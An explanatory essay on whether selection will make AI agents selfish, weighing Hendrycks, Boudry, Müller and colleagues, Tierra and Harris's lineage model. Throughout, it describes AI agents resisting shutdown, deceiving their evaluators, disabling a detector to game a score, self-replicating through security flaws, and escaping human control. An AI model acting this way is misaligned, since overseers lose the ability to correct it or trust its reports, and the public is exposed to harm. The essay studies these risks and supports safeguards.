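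Suppose 1% of a population of agents inherit a tendency to resist shutdown. If the tendency helps them leave 1.2 copies for every copy an ordinary agent leaves, they make up half the population after about 25 rounds. If people instead look for the tendency and let these agents leave only half as many copies as the others, their share falls to about 1 in 100,000 after ten rounds. The trait and its inheritance are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what determines which agents reproduce.

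### The case for selfish AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the 2023 paper that applied Lewontin's conditions to AI agents. He argued that selection would favour agents that put their own survival and power first. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, examine his argument, which has five main steps:

1. AI systems differ, some succeed better than others, and later systems keep features of the successful ones, so natural selection acts on them.
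2. Companies and governments compete, so they will adopt the most effective agents available and hand over more and more decisions to them.
3. Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, because individuals that protect themselves and gather resources tend to leave more offspring.
4. The conditions under which altruism evolves are unlikely to hold for AIs that surpass people in every kind of thinking.
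5. The most selfish AIs will therefore spread, and people will lose the competition because AIs can copy themselves and change much faster than living things.

Step 4 concerns two exceptions to selfishness in biology. Animals often help close relatives, who share many of their genes, and they may help others that are likely to return the favour. People and AIs share no genes, and an AI that does everything better than people may need nothing from them.

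Hendrycks supports step 2 by pointing to the move from symbolic programs, which people could follow fairly easily, to neural networks, whose abilities are very hard to predict. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It doesn't show that selfish agents perform better, which the argument also needs. An agent that is supposed to pay a company's invoices on time does that job worse if it spends the money on computers for itself.

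### Selection by people

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that farm animals meet them too. Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting traits. Selection in the wild has made selfishness common, but people have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding.

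Under one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. This doesn't make them safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

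AI development also differs from typical biological evolution in other ways, which Boudry and Friederich describe with a framework that Godfrey-Smith published in 2009:

| | Typical biological evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mostly small, random changes | Often large changes that somebody designed |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
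| What decides which variants reproduce | The environment | People with some foresight |

They consider control over selection the most important difference, because a breeder can get docile animals even from random mutations.

Market competition might take that control away, since a company that selects for safety could lose to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators demanded it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

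They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than an aircraft and that its workings are harder to understand. But the aviation example has a further weakness. Customers can select against a fault only if they find out about it, and a data leak is much easier to miss than an aircraft crash.

An AI could also understand what its breeders want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain. They say deception could evolve only if each generation became slightly more selfish without provoking an effective response from the designers, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

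Their reply counts against the idea of an AI that schemes from the start, but deception in the biological sense doesn't require any prior aim. Ofria's case supports both sides. His digital organisms evolved to pass his test without understanding it, which shows that selection can produce hidden misbehaviour under a human breeder. But he eventually found a check that worked, so a breeder who keeps watching can sometimes remove it.

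Boudry and Friederich think that if advanced AIs designed their own successors, those AIs would choose deliberately, so selection still wouldn't be blind. That weakens the comparison with wild animals, but it offers people little protection, since the AIs doing the selecting might have different goals from people. Boudry and Friederich say their argument doesn't rule out other kinds of AI catastrophe.

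### Selection without a breeder

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built a simulation called Tierra to see how programs would evolve without a breeder selecting them. It was a block of computer memory in which small programs copied themselves, competing for space and processor time. Random errors changed some of the copies, and the system removed programs to free up memory. Ray didn't score the programs on any task, so a program succeeded if it left copies.

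Ray's first program had 80 instructions, including a routine for copying itself. Before long, a program with only 45 instructions appeared. It had no copying routine and used its neighbours' instead. Its short length let it reproduce quickly, but only while longer programs were nearby. Some of the longer programs then evolved resistance to these parasites. Others captured the processor time of any parasite that tried to use their code.

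Müller and colleagues conclude from decades of such experiments that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra is strong evidence that these traits don't require intelligence, training on human text or a designer who wants them.

Tierra is much weaker evidence that a population of AI variants would keep getting more capable. It eventually stopped producing anything new. When Russell Standish measured the complexity of its programs, he found no growth. The programs also ran inside a simulation they couldn't leave, with an instruction set Ray had designed to tolerate changes. An AI agent on the internet would need far more memory and processing power for each copy, and the owners of the computers it ran on would try to remove it.

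### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues published their warning about evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In what they call a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls. They worry most that AI development will move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario.

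They think breeding AI is more dangerous than breeding animals. Farmers select cows for milk, which doesn't help a cow escape from the farm, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help them avoid control. Evolving AI could also become dangerous before it reached human ability, because harm doesn't require high intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

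*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is a longer version of Boudry's PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. Boudry argues that developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

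Chess is a convenient example for Boudry because skill at chess is useless for escaping from a computer. Developers also select general-purpose agents for writing code and finding security flaws, skills an escape would require. Boudry is right that being able to escape is different from trying to, but an agent may cross a boundary to finish a task without wanting to survive or reproduce. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents seems to have been such a case, and explaining it doesn't require evolution in the wild.

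The two sides also disagree about whether selection by many independent people still counts as breeding. Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify a published model. A company may select for obedience, but later users may select for attracting attention, avoiding filters or attacking computers. They think this resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and people still chose the traits. Since different breeders want different things, he expects many kinds of AI rather than a single selfish kind.

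Suppose 10,000 groups modify the same model, and all but ten select for obedience. The typical variant will be obedient, as Boudry expects, but the other ten groups will produce something else. Having many groups makes little difference if the danger comes from what most AI systems are like. But if one badly chosen variant can do great harm or copy itself without help, the ten groups matter more than the other 9,990. Dogs are a poor guide here because a dangerous dog can't be copied quickly in large numbers, as an AI model can.

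### Faults that breeders can't see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding AI systems can go wrong even under full human control. As the systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behavior, because nobody will understand how they work inside. Biologists would call this selecting on the phenotype, an organism's observable traits. Judging systems this way limits how well people can test for rare catastrophic failures.

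Suppose a change raises an agent's score enough that it leaves 1% more copies, but also makes it do something catastrophic once in a million tasks. In each round, breeders who test every agent on 1,000 tasks will catch only about 1 in 1,000 of the agents with this fault. Even if they delete every agent they catch and never select for the fault itself, the change will spread from 1% of the population to about 47% in 500 rounds.

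Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that people will probably have to judge AI by its outward behaviour, and that this carries some risk. He answers that breeders did the same for thousands of years, since they knew nothing about genes. But he and Friederich also report that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato became poisonous. A farmer who grew poisonous potatoes harmed a limited number of people and could go back to the old variety, whereas a company that installs a faulty agent on millions of computers may not be able to correct its mistake.

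The argument about rare failures shows that control over reproduction is only as useful as the information people have when they decide what to copy. It doesn't show that AI will become selfish, because it applies equally to an agent that misreads a drug dose once in a million prescriptions.

Müller and colleagues also say that deception could give AI systems leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate the people whose text they learned from and their future copies don't depend on how well they fool anyone. He adds that developers train against deceptive behaviour when they notice it, so it currently reduces a model's chances of survival. That may well be true of deception they notice, but unnoticed deception isn't penalised this way and could even help a model pass its tests.

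### A model of AIs that design their successors

Harris asks what selection would do if AIs designed and proposed their own successors and people decided how much computing power each program received. In his model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power it receives.

His starting point is a theorem by the British statistician Ronald Fisher. When offspring are exact copies of their parents, the average fitness of a population can't fall. In each generation it rises by

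variance of fitness / average fitness.

If half the population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by 0.5. The fitter half produces three quarters of the next generation, so that generation's average fitness is 2.5.

Fisher's rule fails when there is mutation, because most mutations are harmful. AI that designs its own successors fits the rule even less well, since a successor may have little in common with its parent. Harris represents the possible designs as an infinite tree. Each program is a point with branches to the successors it might propose, and development only moves outwards.

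In such a tree, a program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-term success. Suppose program A has fitness 3, but it and all its descendants design successors with fitness 1. Program B has fitness 1, but it and its descendants design successors with fitness 2. If each starts with one copy, A's lineage grows to 3 and stays there, while B's has 1 after one generation, 2 after two and 16 after five. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent. If *Z*(*s*) is the size of a lineage after *s* generations, then

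lineage exponent = the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows.

Over the long run, A's lineage grows by an average factor of 1 per generation and B's by a factor of 2, so B's descendants take over. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly judges an agent by its descendants.

Even so, average fitness doesn't have to rise. Suppose each program designs only one kind of successor, and each successor has half the fitness of its parent. There are no alternatives to select from, so fitness falls towards zero. Even if people refuse to run the bad successors, they can't make the programs propose better ones.

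Harris then adds a condition called *η*-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, *η*, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. He proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value the programs can reach.

Suppose *η* is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 10. An unlocked program can leave at most nine unlocked successors on average, because at least a tenth of its offspring are locked. A locked program with fitness 9.8 leaves an average of 9.8 locked successors. After 100 generations, the locked line has multiplied about 5,000 times as much as the unlocked programs could have. Eventually, nearly all the running programs are locked copies of very good designs, while a shrinking minority keeps trying new ones.

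A weaker condition, in which every program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, isn't enough. It sets a lower bound on the population's long-run growth, but average fitness can still fluctuate forever. And if fitness has no upper limit, programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers even with locking.

Locking resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, which kept old agents available when new ones turned out badly. But an old program may become less useful as the world changes. Harris assumes that a locked copy keeps its fitness forever. Landry and Ellen reject this kind of assumption, arguing that a fixed core would fall behind its surroundings.

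### When deception pays

Locking preserves whatever earns computing power, even if it isn't what people wanted. Harris considers a case in which fitness has two parts:

fitness = capability + deception.

Capability here means the resources an AI earns by being useful, and deception means the extra resources it gets by misleading the people who judge it. If the two vary independently, the total is highest only when both are at their maximum. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, selection therefore increases both to their maximum.

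Suppose honest agents have fitness 10 and equally capable deceptive agents have fitness 13. If 1% of the agents are deceptive at first and the trait passes unchanged to their descendants, deceptive agents will outnumber honest ones after about 18 generations, even if no agent planned this.

The result depends on deception increasing fitness. If judges catch and delete deceptive agents often enough, that part of the sum becomes negative and selection works against deception. In this example, honest and deceptive agents reproduce equally well when judges catch and delete about 23% of the deceptive agents in each generation. Researchers could therefore study the dispute between Müller and Boudry by measuring how often deception succeeds and how much it reduces fitness when it fails. An average detection rate may mislead them, however, because the agents that are hardest to detect will leave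 the most descendants.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgment. Agents then couldn't gain more of it by charming a judge, but he acknowledges that they could still game the score. The agent that disabled its detector in the Darwin Gödel Machine had no human evaluator to persuade, but anyone who trusted its perfect score would have been wrong about the agent.

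Objective criteria remove one reason for deception to spread but leave another. They work well for packing spheres, but nobody has an exact score for advising patients or managing a company. Combining scores with human judgment would help if agents that game the score usually fail to convince a human examiner who can inspect their work.

Harris also shows that high average fitness may not be enough. If a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, a tiny share of such programs can outweigh the benefits of all the others. His model also leaves out lineages that respond to one another and people who change the rules when they see trouble. The model is useful for finding which assumptions lead to a given result, but it can't predict how likely that result is.

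### Controlling reproduction

Everyone in this debate agrees that uncontrolled replication would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say AIs competing and reproducing outside human control could become aggressive and resist shutdown, as Hendrycks fears. Boudry supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them.

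Researchers disagree about how close AI systems are to evolving as organisms do. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which current AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, exploiting security flaws to do so. They accept that this behavior isn't yet the result of evolution, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Copying alone wouldn't be enough for evolution. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves without changing and so don't adapt. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers can't evolve to replace humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it.

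The biological evidence is mixed on how easily domesticated populations go feral. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have returned to the wild, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive there, but some succeed anyway. Present AI models depend on expensive computers and on people who keep them running, but a feral AI agent might not need to own the computers if it could steal time on them.

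Müller and colleagues want human control over reproduction to be complete, because imperfect control favours variants that can escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But imperfect control can still succeed. Suppose each agent makes 50 copies and defenders delete 99% of them. On average, only half a copy survives per agent, so the population soon dies out. If defenders can delete only 97% of a new variant's copies, 1.5 survive on average and the variant spreads. The outcome depends on whether such a variant appears before the population dies out, so defenders have a strong reason to act while the population is small.

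If they fail, Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, with domesticated AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a parasite needs its host, and AIs that could run their own power stations and factories wouldn't need people. Competitors have fewer reasons for restraint, and Boudry himself mentions that humans drove several large animals to extinction. He replies that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated AIs as well as people, so his optimism depends on the domesticated ones being at least as capable and staying on our side.

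Müller and colleagues argue that with so much at stake, governments shouldn't wait for certainty. Boudry objects that precaution can also lead to deaths, as when countries suspended a COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots although COVID itself caused far more clots. He accepts that the case for caution is stronger when harm could be catastrophic and irreversible. Banning the release of self-replicating agents would mean giving up much less than banning AI research, which may be why both sides can support it.

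A ban needs a way to recognise the systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check for five properties. They don't discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it shows how such an assessment might work:

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Can it start new copies by itself? | No, a fixed program outside the agents decides when to make one |
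| Do changes last and pass to later versions? | Yes, in the agents' code |
| Can it produce new variants? | Yes, by editing that code |
| Does anything select among the variants? | Yes, mainly scores on tests that people chose |
| Can it act on the outside world? | Very little, because agents run in isolated environments |

The system meets Lewontin's conditions of inheritance, variation and selection, but the other two answers show why it still isn't like a population in the wild. It would move much closer to an ecosystem scenario if developers let its agents rent their own computers and launch their own copies, even with no improvement in the language model.

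Rana and Singh would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying new versions without supervision. They also want developers to run shutdown tests, keep records of changes to prompts, memories, tools and merged models, and sign each variant so that they can withdraw it. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but the prohibitions and safeguards they list include no numbers. For example, they don't specify how often a shutdown test may fail, so developers can't tell how many tests to run.

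Such rules are easiest to enforce against companies that run their models on their own computers. A developer who has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded, and nobody would keep proper records for an agent running on stolen machines. Regulators therefore have most of their power before release, when they have the least evidence about how the agent will behave in the world.
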